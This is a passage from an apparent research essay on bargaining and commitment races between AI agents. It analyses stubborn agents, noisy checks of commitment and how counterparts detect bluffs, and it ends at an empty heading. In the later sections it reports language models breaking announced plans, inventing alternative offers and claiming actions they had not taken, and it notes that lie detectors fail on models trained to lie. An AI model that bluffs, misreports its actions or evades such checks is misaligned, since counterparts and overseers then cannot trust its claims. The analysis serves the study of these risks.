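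Exact ties are probably rare among people. But two copies of one AI model with the same instructions and the same time pressure would routinely tie, so the theory's exceptional case may be common among AI agents. How much tied agents lose depends on what the stubborn agents around them demand. If the lowest stubborn demand above half the resource is 5.1 units, they lose about 0.2 units, and if it is 7, they lose about 4. Waste also falls slowly as stubborn agents become rarer. In the table above, free agents still waste more than a tenth of the resource when 2% of agents are stubborn.

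Fanning and Wolitzky describe several other conditions that change the outcome:

- **An option to leave.** Suppose either agent can walk away and get 4 elsewhere. A counterpart that became convinced it faced a stubborn demand for 7 would leave instead of accepting 3, so a bluffer gains nothing by convincing it. Compte and Jehiel showed that both sides then drop the pretence and agree at once. The protection fails against a stubborn agent that demands only 5.5, because its offer of 4.5 is better than leaving.
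- **News to come.** If an event such as an election will change how much delay costs each side, both may hold out until then, hoping that the other will turn out to be the one in a hurry. Delay can persist in this case even as stubborn agents become vanishingly rare.
- **Agents that hold firm and then collapse.** If some agents keep to a hard demand for a long time and then accept anything, a counterpart has a reason to outwait every hard demand. The result depends on whether these agents outnumber the truly stubborn ones.

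All of these models assume that agents expect the same things of one another. Wolitzky also asked how much an agent that might be stubborn can guarantee itself if the other side may hold any belief that makes its own behaviour reasonable. For a 2% chance of stubbornness, his formula gives about 2 of the 10 units, less than the agent would get by accepting 3. A reputation for stubbornness can therefore be a strong advantage when agents share a picture of the population, but it may not help between strangers.

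### Experiments with people

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the theory in an experiment published in 2014, which Fanning and Wolitzky summarise. Pairs of participants made opening demands at the same time, and then either could concede at any moment. In one condition, a participant's opponent might be a computer that never moved from a fixed demand, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was. In the control condition, every opponent was human. Participants made the computer's demand more often when computers might be present, so they did imitate stubborn opponents. But many still asked for an equal split, and the standoffs lasted longer than Abreu and Gul's model predicts.

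Heggedal and colleagues repeated the design in 2020 but let participants leave for an outside payment. As Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts, fewer participants imitated the aggressive computers. Total earnings didn't improve, though, because participants left too often.

An older experiment, by Roth and Malouf in 1979, suggests where people's stubbornness comes from. Pairs of participants had to agree before a deadline on how to divide the probability of winning a prize. When both would win the same amount, they always split the probability equally. When the prize was worth three times as much to one of them, agreements clustered around an equal split and a split that gave 75% to the person with the smaller prize, which equalised their expected winnings. Some pairs never agreed. Both divisions are reasonable ideas of fairness, so two sincere people could hold out against each other much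 as Kokotajlo's two AIs do. Participants in these experiments risked modest sums, so the results are better evidence about imitation and delay than about behaviour when conflict is catastrophic.

### How stubborn AI agents are likely to be

Training can make an AI agent stubborn without anyone intending it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that negotiate, sorts language models by how they close a deal. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1 typically open with a favourable figure and hold it, appealing to value and fairness. Grok 4.20 and Doubao 2.0 Pro open the same way but then concede. Some agents refuse offers by stating their minimum instead of engaging with them. Under the theory, the first group would be candidates for stubbornness, and a patient counterpart could outwait the second. But a habit of holding firm isn't a commitment, and a model that holds its price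 in a benchmark might still move if it faced a real loss.

Instructions can also commit an agent. A business may tell its agent never to accept less than 7 and be out of reach when the negotiation reaches an impasse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that people could deliberately use AI agents to commit to actions under complicated conditions, and warns that this can remove any recourse when the stakes are high. An instruction can reflect a real limit, too. In a model by Basak that Fanning and Wolitzky discuss, some bargainers have a private minimum below which they are better off with no deal. They behave exactly like stubborn agents, and bargainers with lower minimums imitate them.

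However, language models don't follow such instructions reliably. In the experiments of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several models playing the seller disclosed the lowest price they would accept, although their instructions forbade it. Firmness also varied greatly between models. On an index of how rigidly a negotiator holds its position, people scored between 0.64 and 0.72, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer. These were small models, and newer ones may behave differently. A counterpart that relied on an average across them would still be badly wrong about most of them.

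An agent's error can have the same effect as a commitment if the agent can't correct it in time. It might misread its own authority or keep repeating an opening figure that it no longer has reason to defend. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that language models could accurately infer what the other side valued but seldom used this to get better deals. Final agreements instead depended heavily on the opening offers. An aggressive claim can therefore influence the deal even when the other agent has no good reason to believe it, and an agent that ought to refuse may not.

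Researchers have studied claims about force much less than claims about price. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which set language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, compared what each model signalled with what it then did. Over 21 games, Claude bluffed in 13% of cases at low levels of escalation, 3% at middle levels and none at high levels. At high levels, its action went beyond its signal 60% of the time. A counterpart that dismissed those high-level signals as bluffs would have been wrong every time. Carrying out a threat in a simulation doesn't show that a model was unable to back down, so these figures don't measure the share of stubborn agents. But they are evidence against assuming that AI agents will bluff whenever bluffing carries no penalty.

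Simple agents may also survive because they cost less to run. Abreu and Sethi, whose work Fanning and Wolitzky describe, modelled a population in which more sophisticated reasoning slightly reduces flexible bargainers' payoffs. Every stable population then contains some stubborn agents. A market of AI agents could also keep some of them if a fixed rule costs less to run than a model that reasons at length about each offer. In such a market, stubborn agents that demand 7 can persist only alongside others that demand 3.

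Developers, however, can change AI agents far more easily than anyone can change a person. If a trained-in rule causes damaging deadlocks, a developer can retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, and the correction reaches every copy. This should reduce stubbornness wherever the failures are frequent and visible. Such corrections do little about a rule that matters only in a rare, catastrophic conflict, because the first failure may come too late to learn from. A stubborn share of 2% also does the most harm in that kind of conflict, where c = −100.

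*Reputational Spillovers* (2026) analyses an agent that bargains in two disputes at once and is either stubborn in both or free to concede in both. Any concession in one dispute reveals that the agent is free to concede, so the other dispute ends immediately too. In equilibrium, once bargaining is under way, the agent never gives way in only one of them. A model that negotiates in thousands of copies is in a similar position if counterparts share what they observe. If one copy backs down, counterparts have good evidence that the others can too, which gives the model's owner a reason to keep every copy holding out.

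Because agents can be copied, stubbornness may also be spread unevenly. If 2% of agents are stubborn because they all run one faulty version of a model, a counterpart that can identify the version should yield to those agents and ignore everyone else's claims. If it can't identify the version, every claimant has the same 2% chance of being stubborn, and the counterpart should yield to them all when c is −100.

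## Allow for checks that are sometimes wrong

A counterpart that can read part of a claimant's code, or tell which model it is dealing with, has some evidence about whether the claimant is bound. The belief threshold still determines when the counterpart should yield, but it must also work out how much a passed or failed check should change its belief. That depends on how often claimants bind themselves, which depends on how counterparts respond to the check. Economists have worked on this circular problem since the 1990s, beginning with a result that seemed to show that commitment is worthless unless it is observed perfectly.

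### Bagwell's example

Models of commitment usually assume that one agent moves first and that the other sees exactly what it did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first assumption and slightly relaxed the second. In his example a leader and a follower each choose between two actions, S and C. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out the payoffs, with the leader's given first:

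| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets one unit more from C than from S. The follower does best to match the leader, getting 2 instead of 1 against S and 4 instead of 3 against C. If they choose at the same time, the leader therefore plays C, the follower matches it, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader can play S, knowing that the follower will match, and get 5, while the follower's payoff falls from 4 to 2. Playing S here is like committing to a demand for 7 in the worked example.

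Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it will treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. But a leader that expects this does better to play C and collect 6, so the follower can't be right to be certain of S. If the follower is certain that the leader plays C, it ignores any report of S, and the leader can do no better than C. As long as neither agent randomises, the only equilibrium gives each of them 4. The leader loses its whole advantage, however small the error rate is.

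### Why the advantage can survive

Van Damme and Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which an agent chooses its action at random with set probabilities. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small. With 1% errors, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A report of C is then as likely to be false as true, so the follower is indifferent between S and C, and it plays S after about 49% of such reports. The leader is also indifferent. Switching to C would gain it one unit if the follower's action stayed the same, but the follower would switch from S to C about half the time, and the leader would then lose two units. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.99 units, compared with 5 under perfect observation.

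The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time and expects a payoff of about 4.01. The leader could therefore keep almost all of its advantage or almost none of it, depending on which equilibrium is played. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a rule for choosing among equilibria, and it selects the one with nearly full commitment. Turocy calculates that this equilibrium exists as long as at least three-quarters of the reports are accurate. At that limit, the leader expects 4.5 and so still keeps half of its advantage.

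This rescue extends beyond one example, but not to every game. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that in games without coincidental ties between payoffs, small noise leaves at least one outcome close to an outcome of the noiseless game. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of markets where this fails, because the payoff from a commitment depends on prices that other agents choose from a continuous range.

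*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives a reason to expect commitment to keep some value in practice. Bagwell's follower ignores the report because it is already certain what the leader did. Real followers are seldom that certain, since they may doubt the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. A follower with any such doubt can learn from a report, and a leader can then gain by influencing what it learns.

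In their own example, only some followers can check the leader's move, and the leader doesn't know whether its follower is one of them. It commits if the chance that its follower can see the move is at least three-quarters, and doesn't commit if the chance is two-thirds or less. These thresholds are close to the 71% of counterparts that had to be looking before binding was worthwhile in the blindfold example, with c at 0.

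### What people do with an unreliable report

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on economics students in Berlin, who played for money. A leader who played S received 4.80 Deutschmarks if the follower also played S and 1.60 if the follower played C. A leader who played C received 6.40 if the follower played S and 3.20 if the follower also played C. The follower's best reply was always to match the leader's move.

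The experimenters assigned 40 students to each of three groups, in which reports of the leader's move were wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time. In the group without errors, followers saw the leader's written decision. In the other two groups, followers received a sealed envelope that contained the leader's real move and had the report on the outside. The report depended on a numbered chip drawn from an urn. Students kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with 10% errors.

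| Error rate | Leaders playing S, first round | Leaders playing S, last round | Both played S, all rounds | Both played C, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

Bagwell's prediction fits only the opening rounds with 10% errors, when most leaders played C. With experience, leaders learned that followers believed the reports. Followers who received a report of S replied with C in only 16 of 212 cases, although in Bagwell's equilibrium they always do. The 2000 version, also titled *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, again found no support for the prediction among experienced players.

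The final rounds are consistent with the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured, but the samples are too small to confirm it, especially for followers who received a report of C. The group with perfect reports also behaved oddly, and Huck and Müller suspect that its leaders got bored and switched to C for a change. Two leaders in the ten-round session chose C almost every time because they thought S was riskier. This is more relevant to dangerous conflicts, because their worst possible payoff was 1.60 and one would expect more of this caution when failure is catastrophic.

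### The worked example with an unreliable check

Suppose that only one agent, the claimant, can bind itself to demand 7 of the 10 units. Every claimant says that it is bound. The counterpart runs a check that is wrong with probability e, whether the commitment is real or feigned, and both agents know e. If the counterpart yields after a pass and refuses after a fail, binding is worth 7(1 − e) + ce to the claimant. Feigning is worth 7e + 5(1 − e), or 5 + 2e. Binding is therefore better only when

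e < 2/(9 − c)

With c at 0, this cutoff is 2/9, or about 22%. For a demand of x units, it becomes (x − 5)/(2x − 5 − c):

| Conflict payoff c | Demand of 6 | Demand of 7 | Demand of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| −20 | 3.7% | 6.9% | 12% |
| −100 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.5% |

An agent that stands to lose 100 in a conflict won't bind itself to a demand for 7 if the check is wrong even one time in fifty, because too many of its real commitments would fail the check. It can tolerate a less accurate check when it demands more, because it gains more when the demand succeeds. If the error rate is above the cutoff for a demand, binding is never worth more than feigning, however the counterpart responds to the check. The two are worth the same if the counterpart yields to every claimant whatever the check shows.

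Below the cutoff there are three equilibria. In one, claimants never bind themselves and counterparts refuse every demand. The check makes no difference there, because a counterpart that is sure nobody binds treats every pass as a false pass. This is Bagwell's result again, and it is the peaceful outcome that the argument for easily faked commitments relies on.

In the opposite equilibrium, claimants always bind and counterparts always yield, because counterparts treat every fail as a false fail. A claimant who only pretended to bind would also get 7, so without a check this equilibrium would not last if binding lowered a claimant's payoff slightly more than pretending did. A reasonably accurate check prevents this. Suppose that binding lowers the payoff by 0.1 units more, c is 0 and the check errs 10% of the time. Counterparts then need to refuse after only about 9% of failed checks to make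 binding worthwhile. About 86% of claimants bind, and 0.8% of encounters end in conflict.

The remaining equilibrium is mixed. The claimant binds just often enough that a pass leaves the counterpart at its belief threshold. When c is 0, that threshold is 40%, so the claimant binds with probability 2e/(3 − e). The counterpart always refuses after a fail and yields after a pass with probability 5/(7 − 9e), which makes binding and feigning worth the same to the claimant. A conflict occurs when the claimant is bound and the counterpart refuses, whether after a fail or after a pass.

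| Error rate e | Claimant binds | Counterpart yields after a pass | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 72% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 82% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 14% | 96% | 3.3% |
| Just under 22% | 16% | 100% | 3.6% |

Bluffers benefit from the rare agents that really bind themselves, because those agents give the counterpart a reason to believe a passed check. At e = 10%, the claimant expects about 5.16 units and the counterpart about 4.66.

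### Where the danger is greatest

In the mixed equilibrium, conflict increases with the error rate until the cutoff, above which nobody has a reason to bind. The most dangerous check is therefore one just accurate enough to make binding worthwhile. The effect is much stronger if counterparts respond like the followers in Huck and Müller's experiment, who treated the report as the move itself. Every claimant would then bind whenever the error rate is below the cutoff, and every false fail would start a conflict. Conflict would occur in 10% of encounters at a 10% error rate and in nearly 22% just below the cutoff.

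Which error rates count as middling depends on the stakes. With c at −100, the most dangerous check errs about 1.8% of the time, which most people would consider good. If counterparts follow it literally, about 1.8% of encounters end in a conflict that leaves each side with −100. In the mixed equilibrium, about seven in a million do, because claimants hardly ever bind. So the risk of conflict can depend far more on how literally counterparts take a check than on how accurate it is.

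These figures are for a check that is equally likely to err in either direction. If the check rejects real commitments at rate g and accepts bluffs at rate f, an agent gains by binding when g(7 − c) + 2f is less than 2. Raising g therefore discourages binding 3.5 times as much as raising f by the same amount when c is 0, and more than 50 times as much when c is −100. A check that often rejects real commitments removes the incentive to race, but one that errs only by accepting bluffs leaves the incentive in place as long as counterparts still believe the check. These results also require both agents to know the error rates, which agents that trust a check too much do not.

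The conclusion depends just as much on the assumption that refusing a bluffer is harmless. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a claimant that takes a share of a resource while the responder sees only a noisy signal of how much. The responder can accept or contest the claim, and contesting it destroys the whole resource. The paper's examples include military construction on disputed islands and a factory whose emissions a regulator can't measure exactly.

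A responder that always accepted would tempt the claimant to take more than the whole resource. It must therefore contest claims that look too large, and sometimes it contests one that only looked that way. If errors in reading the claim follow a normal distribution, his formula gives these conflict rates for a resource of 10 units:

| Standard deviation of the error | Conflict |
|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 0.3% |
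| 1 unit | 4.5% |
| 5 units | 30% |

Here, conflict keeps increasing as the check's signal gets worse. Letting the claimant send a message about its claim doesn't help, because the claimant would always say the claim was modest.

The choice between the two models depends on what happens after a refusal. A bluffing AI agent that has only announced a demand can drop it and split the resource. Wolitzky's model better fits an agent that has already seized computing power or moved money, because that agent can't back down as easily.

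His results for repeated claims also bear on how to use a check. If the claimant can see the responder's reading, the responder can set a threshold and credibly threaten lasting conflict when a reading crosses it, which can keep claims modest. If the reading is private, a broad class of strategies can't deter the claimant from taking everything, though patient agents can still make conflict rare. When a single rejection leads to permanent conflict, the probability of permanent conflict approaches 1 as the claims continue.

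### When both agents can bind

Noise has a different effect in a commitment race because both agents can bind. Suppose each agent chooses whether to bind before seeing anything about the other. An agent that stays free then runs the check, yielding after a pass and refusing after a fail. If two free agents both yield by mistake, they split the resource evenly. When c = 0, in one equilibrium each agent binds with probability (2 − 7e)/(5 − 10e). In another, agents bind less often and free agents sometimes refuse even after a pass, as in the mixed equilibrium above.

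| Error rate e | Frequent binding: each binds | Conflict | Rare binding: each binds | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 32.5% | 15% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 14% | 7.7% |
| 22% | 16% | 8.5% | 16% | 8.5% |

The two equilibria meet at the cutoff and then disappear, leaving ignoring every claim as the only symmetric equilibrium in which agents expect anything close to 5. If agents already race because they can see each other's commitments clearly, adding noise reduces conflict from 16% to 8.5%, and to zero past the cutoff. Introducing a check where agents ignore claims has no effect until the check is about 78% accurate, at which point conflict can jump from zero to 8.5%. Further improvements in accuracy make things better or worse depending on which equilibrium the agents settle into.

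So when only one side can bind itself, or when both can but rarely do, checks of middling accuracy are the most dangerous. When both sides bind themselves often, a perfect check is more dangerous.

### Stubborn agents and good checks

In all of these cases, ignoring the check is an equilibrium because everybody knows that nobody binds. Stubborn agents remove that certainty. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) adds this kind of uncertainty to Bagwell's problem by giving the leader information about itself that the follower lacks. A stubborn agent in the worked example has such information, because it knows that it won't retreat and its counterpart doesn't know this.

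Suppose that 2% of claimants are stubborn, the check errs 1% of the time and c is 0. Even if no free agent binds, 67% of the claimants that pass are really bound, well above the belief threshold of 40%, so the counterpart should yield after a pass. A free agent then expects 6.93 from binding and only 5.02 from feigning, so free agents bind as well, and ignoring claims is no longer an equilibrium. If both sides can bind, the only symmetric equilibrium is the one with frequent binding. Each agent binds about 39% of the time, and 16% of encounters end in conflict, almost exactly as they would with a perfect check.

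The same stubborn agents do not cause this damage when the check is less accurate. At e = 10%, only about 16% of the claimants that pass would be stubborn, so counterparts can keep refusing. In general, ignoring the check is safe only while the stubborn share is below 2e/(3 − e), which is 6.9% when e is 10% and 0.7% when e is 1%.

Higher stakes make this limit much tighter. If one claimant in a thousand is stubborn, c is −100 and no check exists, the counterpart should refuse. If there is a check that errs 1% of the time, a claimant that passes has a 9% chance of being stubborn, so the counterpart should yield. Free agents then gain by binding, because 1% is below the cutoff. A few stubborn agents that did little harm while nobody could identify them can therefore restart the race once a good check identifies most of them.

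### When looking has a price

An accurate check may still cost money. Felix Várdy studied a follower that must pay a small fee to see the leader's move. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report his finding that the leader's advantage disappears in every equilibrium without randomisation, however small the fee. Bagwell's reasoning applies here, because a follower that is sure of the leader's move won't pay to confirm it.

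Morgan and Várdy (2004) tested this kind of game with human players in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*. Their later theoretical paper, *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013), found that when observing has a small cost, payoffs in many standard games are the same as with no observation. But commitment regains its value if agents are less than fully rational. The followers in Huck and Müller's experiment believed reports that fully rational players could have ignored, so a real agent's commitment may well be worth something even when the theory for perfect reasoners gives it no value.

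Randomisation makes commitment workable here too. In the worked example with c at 0, suppose the counterpart can run a perfect check that lowers its payoff by 0.3 units. Checking saves it 3 units whenever the claimant is bound, so it is willing to check if at least one claimant in ten binds. In the mixed equilibrium exactly one in ten does, the counterpart checks five times in seven, and 2.9% of encounters end in conflict. If the check lowers the counterpart's payoff by less, the conflict rate falls in proportion.

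The result may change again if the follower can choose how precise its check is. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) analyses a contest in which the follower can spend resources on a more or less precise signal. The contest has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, and the leader's payoff is even higher there than in the ordinary contest with perfect observation. So letting AI agents decide how carefully to inspect one another doesn't guarantee that they will stop binding themselves.

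### Commitments that may not hold

In the cases so far, the check is unreliable but the binding always works. An AI agent may also try to bind itself and fail, for example because its training didn't produce a firm enough disposition or because its owner can still override it. In the classic treatment, Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), two bargainers make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each can stick to its own or back down. Backing down brings a loss, and each bargainer learns the size of its own loss only after making its demand. Neither knows the size of the other's.

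In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) summarises Crawford's result that bargainers can fail to agree, and that when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. This is surprising, because one would expect bargainers who can nearly always back down to reach a deal.

A simplified version of the worked example shows why they sometimes don't. Suppose each agent that demands 7 has a probability h of getting stuck with the demand, and both learn who is stuck when the demands clash, which is closer to the case Dutta himself studies. An agent that gets stuck alone wins 7 instead of 5, and one that gets stuck against another stuck agent gets c instead of 3. If the other side also demands 7, the demand is still worthwhile when h is below 2/(5 − c), which is the belief threshold again. With c at 0 and h at 10%, each agent demands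 7 whatever the other does, because it will probably be able to retreat, and 1% of encounters end in conflict. If h were above 40%, a demand by one side would deter the other, and they could avoid conflict altogether.

The economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen developed the point in 2008. In their model, bargainers can attempt to bind themselves at a small cost. If attempts always succeed, three outcomes are possible. Either side may take the whole surplus, or both may try to bind, with a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds only with probability q, the only outcome is that both sides attempt to bind and conflict follows with probability q². *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* draws the lesson that incompatible attempts may be unavoidable when negotiators must commit beforehand and can't be sure of success.

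This result is harsher than the simplified example because of the size of the demand. Suppose a bound agent takes all 10 units, c is 0 and q is 90%. An agent that gives way to a rival's attempt expects 0.5 units, which is its half of the resource in the 10% of cases where the rival's binding fails. An agent that also attempts to bind expects 0.95, because it takes everything if only its own binding holds. If the rival's binding holds, conflict leaves the agent no worse off than giving way, so it does better by trying. Both agents therefore try, and 81% of encounters end in conflict. If binding were certain, q would be 100%, the rival's attempt would never fail, and an agent would lose nothing by giving way.

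A demand for 7 leaves the other side 3 units to lose, so both agents always attempt to bind only while q is below 40%. Above that, they can hold back some of the time, and the chance of conflict stays at 16% in the symmetric equilibrium. Leaving the other side something worth keeping therefore limits the damage from commitments that may not hold, much as it does when commitments are certain.

Commitments can also wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models negotiators whose commitments decay at random and who can commit again once free. The two sides first commit to incompatible offers, then wait until one side's commitment decays and they agree. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the agreement. An AI agent's commitment can wear off in the same way if its owner retrains or overrides it after a deadlock.

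## Test how well AI agents detect false commitments, and how sure they are

The previous section assumed that both agents know how often the check errs. In practice a counterpart has to estimate those error rates, and if it overrates the check, it can do worse than with no check. A judge therefore has to test both how accurate the check is and how accurate the counterpart thinks it is.

Suppose that 20% of the claimants demanding 7 are bound. The counterpart can overrate its check in two ways:

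| Mistake | Error rate believed | Real error rate | Chance of real binding, as believed | Real chance | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a pass, c = 0 | 10% false passes | 50% | 69% | 31% | 40% |
| Trusting a fail, c = −100 | 1% false fails | 40% | 0.3% | 10% | 1.9% |

In the first row, the counterpart is too credulous. It thinks only 10% of bluffers pass its check, but 50% do, along with 90% of bound claimants. When a claimant passes, the counterpart yields and gets 3, although refusing would be worth about 3.45. Its expected payoff over all claimants is 3.74, compared with 4 if it had no check and refused everyone.

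The dismissive error in the second row does far more damage. The check accepts 10% of bluffers, as the counterpart believes, but it also rejects 40% of bound claimants. After a fail the counterpart refuses, expecting about 4.7 units. Its true expected payoff is −5.5, and 8% of all encounters end in conflict instead of the 0.2% it anticipated. A counterpart that knew the check's true error rates would yield after a fail too and get 3 units, so the whole loss of 8.5 units comes from misplaced confidence.

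Credulity matters most when conflict is mild, and dismissiveness when it is catastrophic. With c at −100, a claimant that passes the check in the first row still has a 31% chance of being bound, so yielding is right and credulity is harmless. With c at 0, a claimant that fails the check in the second row has only a 10% chance of being bound, so refusing is right and dismissiveness is harmless.

The margins for error differ too. With c at 0, yielding after a pass stays correct until the false-pass rate reaches about 34%. With c at −100, refusing after a fail is correct only if the check misses fewer than about 7% of bound claimants. To be 95% sure of that, the counterpart would have to try the check on 42 agents it knows to be bound, and the check would have to identify all of them correctly. Few agents will have such a sample of their rivals.

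### What one agent can examine in another

An agent that says it is bound is claiming that it has no way to back down. A counterpart that finds an override has proved the claim false, but one that finds no override may have missed it. Inspection can also miss a real commitment. If an agent is stubborn because of its training, a counterpart that looks for a locked contract or a fixed line of code will find neither and may conclude that the agent is bluffing.

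| What the counterpart examines | What it can learn | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Source code or model weights | How these files behave on the inputs it tries | Whether the claimant is using these files, and how they behave on other inputs |
| Hardware attestation, a chip's signed report of the software it has loaded | Which program was on that chip at that moment | What the program will decide, and what runs on other chips |
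| Cryptographic proofs | That a system performed a stated computation, or locked up a stated asset | Whether the claimant can act by some other route |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Whether internal patterns linked to lying are present | Whether those patterns survive training to conceal them |
| Test scenarios | What the agent does in the test | Whether it does the same when it knows the stakes are real |
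| Track record | What the agent did before | Whether its model, instructions and incentives are still the same |

A counterpart learns less from reading an agent's code when the agent is a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a contract. The counterpart can learn more by running a copy, refusing its demand and seeing whether it gives way. But developers guard their models' weights, and an agent that hands over a copy also lets the counterpart search for arguments that would make it concede.

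*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to schemes in which each agent's commitment depends on the other's. Such schemes require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Instead, the paper proposes that agents announce plans and then each decide whether to join. If all of them join, the environment carries out the plans, and if any agent declines, they all act freely. Because the environment enforces the plans, the agents don't need to inspect one another. An agent also can't bind itself alone to a demand for 7, as long as it can't act outside that environment.

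How well interpretability catches a bluffing agent depends on how the model came to lie. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that lie detectors based on a model's internal activations, or on the probabilities it assigns to its words, worked much less well on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie. A developer that wants its agent to bluff convincingly would probably train it to, so a detector tested on instructed lies could have a much higher false-pass rate in a real negotiation than in testing. This could lead to the first mistake in the opening table.

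A simpler check compares what an agent promises with what its set-up allows. *Empty Commitments* describes a checker that does this for promises to users, such as reminders. Against 400 human labels, the checker caught 92% of the failures, and 69% of the replies it flagged were failures. An agent could examine a rival's set-up the same way, checking whether the rival has authority to reject a final offer and whether its owner can overrule it. This can expose a commitment that the rival is unable to keep, but it can't show that the rival will keep a possible one.

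Track records help predict an agent's behavior while conditions stay the same. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of cases when the game had no deadline, but in every game that had one. An opponent that had studied only the games without deadlines would have badly misjudged how GPT-5.2 would act under a deadline.

The hardest part is establishing that the system that passed the check is the one that will act. The owner could change the program after the inspection, negotiate through a different one, or leave the final decision to a person. Attestation helps if the inspected program also holds the only key that can sign a deal, because then no other copy can concede. But the counterpart still needs to know that the owner can't issue a second key or agree to a concession outside the system.

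### How often AI agents do what they announce

A direct test of detection would give some agents a real way to bind themselves and let others only pretend to. Their counterparts would examine the claims, state how likely each was to be true, and then yield or refuse with something at stake. None of the experiments below does all of this. They measure whether agents carry out announced plans they are free to abandon, how well agents spot lies, and how they respond to claims they can't check.

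In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine language models in six games, with groups of three to five. One was the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. The experimenters told the model what it and the others had announced, then asked for its real action. The models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

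The models also broke their announcements more often when they could gain without harming the group (72.9% of the time) than when their gain would come at the group's expense (38.4%). The models had not chosen these announcements, which may have made them easier to abandon, and nothing bound the models to them. The experiment is still relevant to an agent that merely announces a demand for 7, since most of the models readily dropped an announcement once another action benefited them more. It can't show what a model would do if it had bound itself.

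A companion study let the agents write their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds of the same six games. In each round an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The experiment covered 126 conditions and about 126,000 individual decisions. In groups made up of a single model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

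| Model | Lowest rate across the six games | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

A counterpart that had learned a model's habits in one game would therefore know little about the model's honesty in another. Agents also sometimes broke their announcements without trying to exploit others. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents typically announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

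The private plans also show how much a counterpart might gain by reading an agent's reasoning. In the Diner's Dilemma, more than 90% of the announcements that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke were already false in the plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one agent must accept a loss or everyone suffers a larger one, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's were. Most of its broken announcements there came from a late change that the plan did not mention. In the earlier experiment with assigned announcements, GPT-5.1 rated the written reasoning in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking, and for most models the reasoning also seldom acknowledged that a promise was being broken. A check that looks for a stated intention to deceive will miss agents that back down without having planned to.

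Agents also make claims that were never true. In *Empty Commitments*, four open-weight models answered 293 requests for later help without any tools to provide it. They made an impossible promise or reported an action they had not taken in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4%, although it also judged its own replies. Stronger models may therefore make fewer accidental false claims, but these results don't show whether they make fewer false claims that serve a purpose.

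Claims of the second kind do occur in negotiation. *LLM Rationalis?* found that some models invented alternative offers, and GPT-o4-mini did so most often. An invented offer is close to a feigned commitment, because a seller with a better buyer waiting has a reason not to lower its price. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), though, buyers that needed large quantities only sometimes posed as buyers that needed little, at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation. Their opening orders still averaged 77.8 units, against 41.6 for the buyers that did need less, so a seller could often tell the two apart by their first offers.

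### How well agents spot each other's lies

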